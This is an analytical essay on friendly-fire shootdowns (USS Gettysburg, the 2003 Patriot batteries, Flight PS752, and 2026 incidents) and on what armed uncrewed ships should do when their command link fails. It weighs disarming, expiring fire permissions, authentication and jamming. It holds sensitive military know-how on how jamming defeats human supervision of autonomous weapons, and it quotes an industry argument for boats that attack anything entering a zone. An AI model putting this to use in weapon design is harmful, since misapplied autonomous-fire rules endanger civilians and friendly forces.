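The investigation also blames an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were functioning. A crew that knows its link is down has reason to doubt an "unknown" label, but once the link has returned, the crew can take the same label as evidence that the aircraft isn't friendly.

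### Two minutes on the cruiser

The evening had already been confusing. The strike group had launched its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, called his superiors to voice concern, and later told investigators that the change had surprised him. Some radio messages went unanswered as the aircraft returned, and people aboard Gettysburg came to believe that all the aircraft had landed.

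Other problems limited what the crew knew at about the same time. Operators in the ship's combat information centre, where the crew tracks contacts and fires weapons, were changing shifts. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know about the IFF malfunction. Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The carrier's E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that could have given an independent view, also had radar trouble, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

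The two Super Hornets appeared as unknown contacts, and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Shukla writes that the leading jet was flying at 300 knots and passing 2,000 feet, and that its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The jet was flying about half as fast as the subsonic missile in the earlier sea-skimmer example, and much higher. The crews had switched off both jets' electronic-warfare equipment to land.

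| Zulu time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 18:00 | Gettysburg loses Link 16 |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 returns |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 | The ship announces that it is engaging and fires the first SM-2 |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires the second SM-2 |
| 23:25 | On the strike group's staff, a legal officer notices friendly symbols on a supposed missile |
| Soon afterwards | A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
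| Almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still given no order to stop |

The detection and launch times come from Shukla. Marine Corps Times reports both launches between 23:25 and 23:26, so the two accounts differ by about a minute. Neither account establishes whether "Stop shooting at us" came before or after the second launch.

The crew of the first jet watched the missile climb and assumed its target was a Houthi drone until it changed course towards them. The crew of the other jet, five nautical miles behind, saw it explode, then saw another launch and made mayday calls. Gettysburg's helicopter was on its final approach when the first missile left the ship. The helicopter crew had received no warning, and the flash overwhelmed their night-vision goggles.

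### Why nobody stopped the second shot

Gettysburg didn't need the admiral's approval to fire. The strike group used "command by negation", which lets a subordinate commander act on a superior's known intentions unless the superior forbids it. A human "on the loop" has the same kind of veto over an autonomous weapon. When the ship's crew radioed that they were engaging a numbered track, the strike group's staff had to recognise the mistake and say no.

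The second launch came about 40 seconds after the first. In the earlier Link 16 example, a hold-fire order took 16 seconds at worst, so an order from someone with authority within about 20 seconds of the first launch could have prevented the second, even over a slow data link. To save the first jet, the order would have had to be hold fire rather than cease fire, and the crew would have had to act on it before the missile reached its target.

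The battle watch captain supervised operations for the strike group's staff. Investigators found that this officer did not veto the engagement, or direct Gettysburg to hold fire or cease fire, "for almost five minutes" after the first report, while information about a possible friendly-fire incident was spreading. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigation concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in and stopped the second shot.

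At first, this seems to conflict with TWZ's report that calls to cease fire "were ignored or unheard". TWZ doesn't identify the callers or the radio circuits they used. Both findings could be true if the calls came from people with no command over the ship, such as the aircrews, while the officers who could overrule the captain said nothing. "Unheard" could also mean that some message failed to get through. But no published account traces a lost call to a broken link, and a delay of almost five minutes in giving an order is far longer than any delay a working link would have added. Gettysburg is therefore not a clear case of a link delaying an order.

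Anyone in Gettysburg's combat information centre who heard "Stop shooting at us" could have questioned the second launch, but an uncrewed ship would have had nobody aboard to hear the message.

### Did the second missile miss, or did someone turn it off?

The Washington Times writes that the second missile "deactivated before impact". If that meant Gettysburg's crew had sent it a command, this would be a rare example of people stopping a missile in flight. The other accounts describe a miss. Marine Corps Times reports that the jet's crew lit their afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out and felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. It then exploded in the water. The Aviationist gives the distance as 100 feet, which agrees with the crew's estimate, since a Super Hornet is about 60 feet long.

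The evidence better supports a miss. The Washington Times may have mistaken the motor's burnout for a shutdown, but a missile normally coasts for the last part of its flight and can still hit while it does. Shukla puts the burnout only five seconds before the missile passed the jet. Gettysburg could in principle have spoiled the missile's aim by turning away the radar beam that an SM-2 depends on, but no account mentions anyone doing so. The accounts also don't explain why the warhead didn't go off as the missile passed the jet.

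In February 2024, during the same conflict, a German warship mistakenly fired at another friendly aircraft, an American MQ-9 Reaper drone. The missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. Business Insider described the episode in a report carried by Ubirata Online.

### Training or equipment?

The Navy mostly emphasizes human factors. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training between Gettysburg and the rest of the group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for crew members speaking up or stepping in when a decision looks wrong.

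Several things contributed to the first of these. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators that there had been no time to find out that something didn't work and try something else. The cruiser's crew also took little part in planning the night's attack. Shukla writes that they had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which one unit should hand a target to another.

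The investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. It also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators found fault throughout the chain of command, including too much trust in the accuracy of what the ship's technology displayed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander at the time, accepted part of the blame for failing to assess the risk that had built up in the group.

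The equipment faults deserve more weight than the Navy's summary gives them. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but it also describes malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar. A Navy officer told TWZ and other outlets that the IFF fault wasn't confined to Gettysburg or even to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system, and its surface-warfare training centre has led 15 retraining initiatives.

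These explanations are compatible, since faulty equipment removed the evidence that the jets were friendly, and a crew that had trained more with the carrier might have noticed that something was missing. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force in which everyone has a clear picture and all systems work, and that the strike group should have imposed tighter control once it had known problems with IFF and its data links. But the staff could hardly have responded to IFF failures that nobody had reported to them.

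### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system, shot down two allied aircraft within two weeks. On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The leading jet landed safely, but a Patriot battery guarding the base shot down the other, killing both crew members. The American investigation, as summarised by Shukla, found that the battery had detected an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, and that the crew had fired in self-defence. The jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working.

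The battery had poor contact with the rest of the air-defence force. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its own inquiry, the unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The inquiry concluded that this denied them the widest available picture of the airspace. The crew lacked information that might have made them doubt the target, but the inquiry doesn't report a lost order to stop.

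The computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for recognising these missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the jet's descent towards the runway happened to match them. Nobody expected Iraq to use anti-radiation missiles in the area. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

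But the crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. A Patriot platoon leader whom Shukla quotes called the simulated battles unrealistic, with so much happening at once that "all it trains you to do is just react." The self-defence exception made a pause even less likely, because a crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar has a strong reason to fire without asking headquarters. The same reasoning would apply to an uncrewed ship whose software allowed it to defend itself.

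On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had displayed the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battalion's tactical director saw what appeared to be an incoming missile and told the battery to bring its launchers to ready. This wasn't an order to fire, but the battery's system was in automatic mode, so it launched by itself once the launchers were ready.

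A hold-fire order could have stopped this shot only in the interval between readying the launchers and the automatic launch, and nobody knew that such an interval had begun. The people in charge thought they still had to decide whether to fire. An uncrewed ship's designers could create the same problem if the launcher's software responds to "prepare to fire" by doing something other than what the commander expects.

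John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied both shootdowns, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated the system heavily and then given its operators too little training to supervise it. They spent most of their time watching the system work correctly, and had to recognise within seconds when it didn't. Keeping a person at the console was therefore a weaker safeguard than it appeared, even when the link between the person and the launcher was working.

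In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It faulted the IFF system, the highly automatic way crews operated the batteries, and the sharing of data among air-defence systems. The panel found that separate systems lacked the links to exchange tracks and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, although military planners had tended to assume that both happened routinely. Better connections might have helped both crews by giving them another unit's view of the object that their own system had mislabelled.

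### Flight PS752, 2020

The most direct example of a failed message to a commander comes from Iran's account of the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. On the morning of 8 January 2020, a mobile air-defence unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles at the Boeing 737 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on alert for a counterattack.

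The final report by Iran's civil aviation investigators, published in March 2021, describes this sequence:

1. Soldiers moved the unit a short distance during the night and didn't realign its system with north afterwards. Its bearings were then wrong by about 105 degrees.
2. At about 06:12 local time, the airliner took off and climbed away to the west. To the operator, whose directions were wrong, it appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.
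3. Shortly before 06:14 the operator detected it, and about 25 seconds later tried to report it to the coordination centre. The message never reached the centre.
4. About 20 seconds after that, having received no answer, the operator fired the first missile. The second followed about 30 seconds later.

Under Iran's stated procedures, an operator who couldn't reach the centre was not allowed to fire. This rule was the safer one for an unreliable link, but it failed because the operator could physically fire without approval. If the launcher had needed electronic authorisation from the centre, the lost message would have prevented the shot. The case therefore gives some support to having a machine enforce the rule, though such a launcher would also have been useless against a real attack while the radio was down.

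During the roughly 20 seconds of waiting, the operator couldn't tell whether the centre was considering the request or had never received it.

Others have questioned this account. Ukraine's government accused Iran of hiding the true causes. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack or of an order from senior officials, but it called Iran's explanation incomplete and held the Iranian authorities responsible for the conditions that made the shootdown possible, including their decision to leave the airspace open. An Ontario court had ruled in May 2021, in a case that Iran didn't defend, that the missile attack was intentional. An association of the victims' families also holds this view. Iran was investigating its own forces, so the accounts of the misalignment and the failed message depend largely on Iran's word.

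### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command reported the mistake and Kuwait acknowledged it, according to CBN's *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets During Iranian Attacks* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. The United States said it was investigating the cause.

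The Wall Street Journal reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays that account, as does Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report, which adds that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. Central Command declined to comment further. The term "air defences" suggests missile batteries on the ground, but it can include fighters, so the two versions may be compatible. Neither version explains why the radar operators had no sign that the jets were American, or mentions a lost link or an order to stop.

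An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot survived. Central Command's preliminary finding is that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet* (2026). Agence France-Presse, quoted in Political Wire's *Downed F-16 Fighter Jet ‘Incorrectly Targeted’ by Own Side* (2026), noted that the military did not say whether the other aircraft had shot the jet down. Nobody outside the investigation can tell from the preliminary finding whether the fault lay in a sensor, a message or a pilot's decision.

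### What failed in each case

The table separates four kinds of failure. The picture column gives what people believed or the computer indicated about the target. The order column gives any message that should have permitted or stopped the shot. The authority column shows who could fire without asking permission, and the machine column gives the part that equipment or software played.

| Case | Picture | Order | Authority | Machine |
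|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Crew took friendly jets for cruise missiles | Strike group staff gave no order to stop for almost five minutes | Captain could fire unless a superior objected | IFF and Link 16 faults hid signs that the jets were friendly |
| Tornado, 2003 | Battery took a jet for an anti-radiation missile | No known order to stop | Crew could fire in self-defence | Overly broad criteria produced the wrong label |
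| F/A-18, 2003 | Battery took a jet for a ballistic missile | Director ordered launchers ready, not a launch | People believed that the decision to fire was still theirs | Automatic mode launched the missiles |
| PS752, 2020 (Iran's account) | Operator took a departing airliner for an incoming threat | Request to the coordination centre never arrived | Operator fired without the required approval | Misaligned system gave false directions |
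| F-15Es, March 2026 | Kuwaiti forces took American jets for enemies | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| F-16, December 2026 | "Incorrect targeting" | Not public | Not public | Not public |

In every case with a detailed account, including USS Vincennes in 1988, the crew misunderstood the situation before it fired. There is no public evidence in any of these cases that someone sent a timely order to stop and a link then lost it. The lack of contact caused harm earlier, when it kept a crew from learning what other units knew or from asking permission. The links that carry tracks and identities are therefore at least as important for designers to consider as the one that carries the hold-fire order.

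One reason no hold-fire order was lost in these cases may be that the crews fired so soon after deciding. Gettysburg launched within about a minute of announcing its engagement, so few people had time to object. When a commander authorises an uncrewed ship several minutes before it fires, as in the coastguard example, everyone has longer to discover a mistake. Hold-fire orders would then be more common than they have been on crewed ships, and each would depend on the data link.

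## What should an armed uncrewed ship do when its link goes silent?

The vessel in the coastguard example fired because its software kept following the last order it had received. Its designers could have chosen a different rule for its lost-link behaviour, which is what the software makes a vessel do when its link fails, including where it goes and whether it may still fire. An unarmed boat can usually stop or head home, but for an armed one every rule carries some risk.

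### Four rules for a silent link

The most cautious rule disarms the vessel as soon as the link drops. This would have protected the coastguard boat and anyone else a commander had mistaken for an enemy. But even during a two-second interruption, the vessel couldn't fire to protect itself or a ship it was guarding. In the outage model, where the link is down 4.8 percent of the time, it would be disarmed for more than an hour a day.

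A vessel could instead finish the engagements that a commander has already approved and start no others. This stops the software from taking on new targets while nobody can object, and an enemy can't save a target by jamming after the approval. This rule wouldn't have saved the coastguard boat, because the commander had approved that shot before the link dropped. If commanders approve shots earlier, the rule will more often let a ship fire on an outdated approval.

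A third rule allows the vessel to fire only in self-defence, so that an enemy can't jam its link and then sink or board it unopposed. Military Times reports that, according to U.S. Central Command, two Iranian boats tried to seize an American Saildrone in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and US forces destroyed the boats. But the software may mistake a friend for an attacker, as the Patriot crew did with the British Tornado in 2003. The vessel might also have fired on the coastguard boat a few minutes later, since a fast boat that keeps approaching looks like an attacker.

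The fourth rule is to continue under the last orders. An enemy gains least from jamming a vessel that follows this rule, but no one can correct a mistake in its orders until the link returns. If those orders cover a whole class of targets, the vessel can keep finding new ones.

Designers can combine these rules, because threats arrive at very different speeds. A real attacker in the coastguard boat's place would have needed almost 17 minutes to cover the last 18 kilometres, so a vessel that held fire for a minute would have lost little. A supersonic missile arrives from the radar horizon in about half a minute. A vessel could therefore lose permission to fire at boats when the link drops but keep permission to shoot down missiles.

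### The jamming dilemma

If an armed uncrewed ship disarms whenever it loses its link, an enemy can disarm it with a jammer, but if it stays armed, a hold-fire order may never reach it. The ship's software often can't distinguish jamming from a broken antenna, so it can't simply stay armed when jammed and disarm when the antenna fails.

Andrew Loiselle, a retired rear admiral who advises the boat maker Scientific Systems, argues for vessels that can work without communications. "Everybody's jamming everything" in Ukraine and Iran, he told the Daily Caller News Foundation at a 2026 naval exhibition (*The Latest Sign Killer Robots Are Destined To Rule The Waves*). He suggested setting a "geographic fence" and having boats attack anything that enters it. Brian Fitzpatrick of BlackSea Technologies told the same outlet that, depending on the mission, his company's boats can continue after losing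 contact. The outlet took this to include attacks, though Fitzpatrick's quoted words don't mention them. Both men have a commercial interest.

Sam Tangredi, a retired captain who teaches at the Naval War College, similarly argues that uncrewed systems will have to make lethal decisions in wartime without direct human input, according to Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert*.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives more weight to people's ability to intervene. ICRC (2022) calls for effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, with "timely intervention and deactivation". According to ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, supervision requires the operator to understand the situation, have enough time to act, and have a communication link or physical controls. Nobody is aboard an uncrewed vessel to use physical controls,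 so supervision in this sense ends when the link fails. This supports disarming the vessel, or at least limiting what it can do alone.

The US Navy's plans for large uncrewed vessels also assume that people can supervise them. Warrior Maven's *Navy LUSV Drone Boats to Fire Weapons* quotes a Congressional Research Service report that describes two arrangements, one in which operators observe or control a vessel almost continuously and one in which they respond when its software prompts them. Both need a working link.

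Which side has the better case depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a commander considers hitting a friendly boat ten times as bad as letting an enemy boat escape, firing during an outage is justified only if the chance that the target is friendly is below 1 in 11. If letting the enemy boat through would instead be ten times as bad as hitting a friendly one, perhaps because it would sink a crewed destroyer, firing is justified as long as that chance is below 10 in 11. A rule that suits a ship guarding a carrier could therefore be reckless for one patrolling a fishing ground.

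Disarming also prevents fewer useful shots than it first appears if the vessel gets its target data over the same link as its orders, because many of the shots it prevents would have relied on outdated tracks. The loss is greater for a vessel that tracks the target with its own radar.

But if enemies can disarm a fleet by jamming it, its commanders may be under pressure to shoot early. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, argue that uncrewed sensor ships will fail sooner than the ships that carry missiles, and that commanders may fire while they still have a usable sensor picture. Commanders could also fire early if their ships lose permission to shoot when the link fails, because a commander who sees jamming begin and knows it will soon disarm ten vessels has a reason to use those vessels' missiles at once.

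### What American safety guidance recommends

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which covers uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air, leans towards caution. It recommends that a vehicle return to a safe state if it unexpectedly loses contact for a set time, and that the operator's display show the loss immediately. During communications trouble, the vehicle shouldn't select and engage any target that a human hasn't already selected. Even when a human has confirmed a target, the authorisation to engage it should have "an expiration time" suited to the mission.

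Under this guidance, a vessel could finish an approved engagement during an outage, but only for a limited time. Designers don't have to follow the recommendations, though the department expects programme offices to document any departure from them and get the responsible authority to approve the added risk.

The guide defines "safe state" in two ways. In the glossary, it is a state in which the system cannot harm people or anything else, which for a warship would mean disarming. The main text requires only an acceptable level of risk for the circumstances, and counts "weapons armed" as safe when the system is engaging a target. A contractor could therefore build a vessel that stays armed through an outage and still claim to follow the guide. A navy that wants the vessel to disarm needs to write that into the contract.

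The department also wants vehicles to distinguish planned from unexpected losses of contact. If a commander has ordered an hour of radio silence, the vessel shouldn't treat the silence as a failure and head home. It also shouldn't treat jamming that starts during that hour as part of the plan, but with the radios quiet, it may have no way to tell that jamming has started.

Orders that arrive late are another hazard. The guide recommends limiting how long an undelivered message remains valid. Otherwise, a relay could hold an order to fire during a 40-second outage and deliver it after the target had changed course or turned out to be friendly. The department also suggests considering a time limit for every safety-significant command, but a hold-fire order shouldn't expire in the same way. If it did, the vessel might resume its attack without anyone deciding that it should.

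When contact returns, the commander may not know what the vessel has done. In one of the guide's examples, a drone loses its link just after receiving an order to fire. The department recommends that the drone and its weapons return to a planned state once contact resumes, and that people treat any vehicle as unsafe until they have verified its condition. An armed vessel would therefore have to report its position, remaining missiles and launcher state before anyone authorises another shot.

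A poorly chosen safe state can create new problems. In another example, an uncrewed sea craft's steering cable snaps and the craft goes into its preset safe state, which leaves it spinning until it runs out of fuel. An armed vessel could also endanger people without firing if it stopped in a shipping lane or came home with a live launcher.

### Permission that expires

An expiring permission lets a vessel fire for a set time after the commander's last message. Computer networks use similar time-limited permissions, called leases, so that a machine that loses contact can't hold on to a shared file forever. For a missile shot, the process could work like this:

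1. The commander approves the target. The console sends a permission that identifies the vessel, the target, the number of shots and the time at which the permission ends.
2. The vessel checks that the message is genuine and starts a countdown.
3. While the commander still wants the shot, the console sends a new permission every few seconds, and each one replaces the last.
4. Just before the missile's motor ignites, the launcher checks the time. If the permission has ended, the launcher stops the firing sequence and cuts power to the ignition circuit.
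5. If the commander orders hold fire, the console sends the order and stops renewing the permission. If the order gets through, the vessel stops at once. If it doesn't, the vessel can fire only until the last permission runs out.
6. If the link returns after the permission has ended, the vessel reports its condition and waits for a new one.

Suppose the commander in the coastguard example had used a 20-second permission. The link dropped 30 seconds after the approval, so the permission would have run out 20 seconds after that, about a minute before the vessel was due to fire. The coastguard boat would have been safe even though the hold-fire order never arrived.

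The vessel and the console must count the 20-second permission to fire from the same moment. If the vessel starts counting when the message arrives, and the message has waited 12 seconds for a Link 16 slot, the vessel can fire up to 32 seconds after the commander sent the message. Counting from the time of sending avoids this but requires accurate clocks. If the vessel's clock is three seconds slow, it could fire for three seconds too long, so designers need to subtract the largest likely clock error from the permission's length.

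Another method needs no shared clock. The vessel asks for a renewal, starts its own timer when it sends the request, and accepts only a reply to that request. But it must transmit every few seconds, which helps an enemy find it. Panter and Falcone warn that uncrewed ships will already transmit often because they have no crew aboard to monitor their machinery. If the commander sends renewals without being asked, the vessel can listen without transmitting.

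The renewal interval must be short enough that the permission doesn't run out when a few messages get lost. Suppose a permission lasts 20 seconds, and each renewal message takes two seconds to arrive and has an independent 10 percent chance of getting lost. With a renewal every 12 seconds, a single loss is enough for the permission to run out. With one every five seconds, three in a row have to get lost, which has a one in 1,000 chance.

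Frequent renewals have to be automatic, since nobody could press a button every five seconds for ten vessels. An automatic renewal shows that the console and the link are working, but not that the commander still wants the shot. If the commander is hurt or busy, the console might keep renewing an approval that nobody is reconsidering. The console should therefore stop renewing the approval after a minute or two unless a person confirms the target again.

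### What a 20-second permission costs

In the outage model, the link is down 4.8 percent of the time and outages average 30 seconds. At a random moment during an outage, the chance that the link has already been down for more than *L* seconds is e^(−*L*/30). If the console renews the permission continuously while the link works, a vessel with an *L*-second permission is unable to fire for this share of the time:

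(30/630) × e^(−*L*/30).

With *L* at 20 seconds, the time lost is 2.4 percent, or about 35 minutes a day, half as much as for a vessel that disarms as soon as the link drops. With a renewal every five seconds and a two-second delay, the share rises to about 3.3 percent.

In return, the vessel can't launch anything once 20 seconds have passed since the last renewal, however long the outage lasts. The table shows how this limit changes the risk that the vessel fires after the commander has decided to hold fire, assuming the commander stops renewing the permission immediately.

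| Time left before launch | Vessel fires anyway, no expiry | Vessel fires anyway, 20-second permission |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| 10 s | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| 20 s | 2.6% | 0% |
| 60 s | 0.7% | 0% |

If 20 seconds or more remain before launch, the permission always expires in time. If less time remains, the vessel can still fire if the link dropped so recently that the last permission has not expired. A shorter permission would reduce this risk, but the vessel would also more often be unable to fire.

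The zeros depend on the clocks agreeing and the software working. The worst bug would be one that skipped the check before launch, because the commander would be relying on a limit that didn't exist. A hold-fire order would still be worth sending every time, since it can stop a shot within seconds if the link is up.

### Sustained jamming

Jamming doesn't weaken the 20-second limit on new launches. If an enemy jams the link for an hour, no hold-fire order gets through, but the vessel still can't launch anything after the first 20 seconds. The drawback is that it can't fire for the rest of the hour. A longer permission lets it fire for more of that time, but mistakes can then go uncorrected for longer.

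| Length of permission | Unable to fire during ordinary outages | Unable to fire during one hour of jamming |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 2.4% of the time | 59 min 40 s |
| 1 min | 0.6% of the time | 59 min |
| 10 min | practically never | 50 min |
| 1 h | practically never | never |

If permission to fire lasts ten minutes, ordinary outages cause almost no problems. But a vessel needs an hour-long permission to stay armed through an hour of jamming, and it could then fire on an hour-old decision. No permission length both keeps a vessel armed through long jamming and prevents it from firing on an old decision.

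Brief jamming is much less effective. If a vessel's permission to fire lasts 20 seconds and an enemy jams the link for 30 seconds of every minute, the vessel is disarmed for only about ten seconds of that minute, because the permission is renewed whenever the jamming stops. If jamming instead causes random outages that keep the link down half the time, the vessel cannot fire 26 percent of the time when outages average 30 seconds and 47 percent when they average five minutes. To keep the vessel disarmed, the enemy has to transmit almost continuously, which makes the jammer easier to locate and attack.

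Commanders can also set how long permission to fire lasts for each target. An hour may be reasonable for a missile battery on an uninhabited island, which the ship won't confuse with a fishing boat. For a small boat in a busy strait, where that mistake is possible, 20 seconds may be enough. For an attack under planned radio silence, the commander could authorise a shot within a set period, such as 02:00 to 02:10. If plans changed, someone would still have to break the silence to cancel it.

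### Missiles already in flight

A 20-second permission limits when a vessel can launch a missile, but the missile can hit much later. A cruise missile with an 18-minute flight, launched in the last second of the permission, arrives more than 18 minutes after the last renewal. Designers therefore need a separate rule for missiles in flight.

If permission runs out while a short-range interceptor is in flight, it usually makes sense for the ship to keep guiding it with its radar. The flight lasts only seconds, and if the ship turned its radar beam away instead, an enemy could protect an incoming missile by jamming the link at the right moment. The commander can allow for the interceptor's flight time when approving the shot.

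A long-range missile could carry its own expiring permission to strike and divert to empty sea unless it received a renewal before its final approach. But every missile would then depend on its own link. The Tomahawk's two-way link worked only half the time in early tests, so this rule could have wasted a large share of the missiles. The diversion must also be safe, and the Department of Defense recommends that any self-destruct method avoid leaving unexploded weapons behind.

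Loitering munitions, which can circle while an operator looks for a target, are easier to handle. A T38 speedboat fired weapons of this type in Exercise Digital Talon, according to Binnie's *US 5th Fleet arms USV with loitering munitions*. If its link fails, such a weapon could circle for a while and then ditch in a safe area. A one-way attack boat has even more time and can stop when its permission ends, unless it is so close to the target that its software ignores further messages.

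### Limits that still work without a link

Human supervision is only one way to control an autonomous weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, also proposes controls on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack, and on the environment where people use it. Both kinds of control can still work when the link is down.

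A UN group of government experts has drafted similar limits. Its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have states limit which types of target a weapon can engage autonomously, and for how long, where and how many times it can do so. States would also have to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. An expiring permission could count as self-deactivation, so a vessel might satisfy that clause even when no order could reach it.

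A limit on area is of little use if ships that should not be attacked can enter. Loiselle suggested sending out 1,000 boats, each patrolling a block of about one square mile, for a total of about 2,600 square kilometres. With one ship per 200 square kilometres, the average density in the earlier missile-seeker example, an average of 13 ships would be inside at any moment. Patrol boats that followed Loiselle's rule of hitting anything that came in would attack any fishing boats or ferries among them. The Daily Caller News Foundation points out that hospital ships may enter such an area too.

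ICRC (2026) says that people have generally used autonomous weapons against military targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under supervision, but warns that these constraints are loosening. An armed uncrewed ship that loses its link in a crowded strait is unsupervised and has civilians nearby.

The area limit also depends on an accurate position estimate, and jammers often block satellite navigation as well as communications. If a vessel's estimate drifts by one nautical mile an hour without satellites, then after six hours the vessel could be six nautical miles outside its permitted area while its software shows it inside. The software should therefore shrink the permitted area from every side as the uncertainty grows, and forbid firing once no area is left.

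Limiting the number of shots is simpler because the launcher only has to count them. If ten silent vessels carry eight missiles each and all make the same mistake, they could fire 80. A limit of one missile each cuts that to ten, though a vessel that has used its one shot is defenceless against a second attacker. A limit on target type could spare more bystanders than either, but only if the vessel can recognise its target.

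### Delegated Autonomy Levels

The "Delegated Autonomy Levels" in the US Navy's *Fighting Instructions* of February 2026 would set how much a unit may do alone. According to Military Times, a unit's level would depend partly on how well it can sense its surroundings, work out what matters and act on it.

These criteria cover the unit's abilities but not the state of its link, so they don't settle what it should do when the link is lost. If a vessel kept the same level during an outage, it could go on acting alone when nobody could veto its decisions. If the level dropped automatically, an enemy could lower it by jamming the link.

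The Navy could give each vessel two levels of autonomy, one for when a commander can reach it and a lower one for when nobody can. A vessel might, for example, be free to choose targets from an approved list while the link works, but allowed only to defend nearby crewed ships when it fails. The lower level should still let the vessel do what its mission requires. Otherwise, commanders would be tempted to override it before a battle.

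### False orders and failed keys

An enemy who can imitate the commander could make a vessel attack its own side or stop it from firing, without needing to jam the link. The Department of Defense guide gives the example of someone taking over an uncrewed surface vessel and ordering it to ram its host ship. Vessels should therefore obey only commands that they can authenticate by checking who sent them.

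In a common method, the console and the vessel share a secret key. The console uses the key to calculate a short code from each message and sends the code with it. The vessel repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Someone without the key who guesses a 32-bit code has about a one in 4 billion chance of being right. Each message also needs a time or serial number that the code covers, so that the vessel can reject a genuine renewal that an enemy has recorded and sent again. The serial number also lets the vessel reject an old renewal that arrives after a hold-fire order and would otherwise restore permission to fire.

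Firing should take more steps than stopping. The department recommends that a weapon fire only after receiving separate "arm" and "fire" messages in the right order, each from a different action by the controller and addressed to that vehicle. One forged or accidental message then can't launch anything. A single authenticated message would be faster for a hold-fire order. A navy could also let more people send it, such as helicopter crews, but each extra sender's authentication key gives an enemy another chance to steal one and stop the vessel from firing.

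Authentication can also block genuine orders. Military radios change their keys regularly, and Panter and Falcone point out that if a new key loads incorrectly on an uncrewed vessel, somebody has to fix it remotely. They expect power interruptions to be more common on ships without crews, and an interruption can force a vessel to reload its key. A vessel with the wrong key rejects every hold-fire order as a forgery. If its permission to fire expires unless renewed, it also rejects the renewals and soon stops firing, whereas a vessel that continues under its last orders stays armed.

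### If the controlling ship is sunk

The permission also stops arriving if an enemy sinks the destroyer that sends it. One hit could then leave every vessel the destroyer controls unable to fire, so another ship needs to be able to take over sending the permission.

In a normal transfer, according to the Department of Defense guide, the first operator keeps control until the second confirms receiving all the necessary data. A sunk destroyer can't hand over control this way, so the Navy has to choose the successor ship in advance and load that ship's keys into the uncrewed vessel before the mission.

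The hard part is deciding when the successor may take over, because the vessel can't tell whether a silent destroyer has been sunk or jammed. A frigate might take over while the destroyer is still afloat, leaving the vessel obeying both. The destroyer might then stop renewing a permission because it has learned that the target is friendly, while the frigate, unaware of this, grants a new one.

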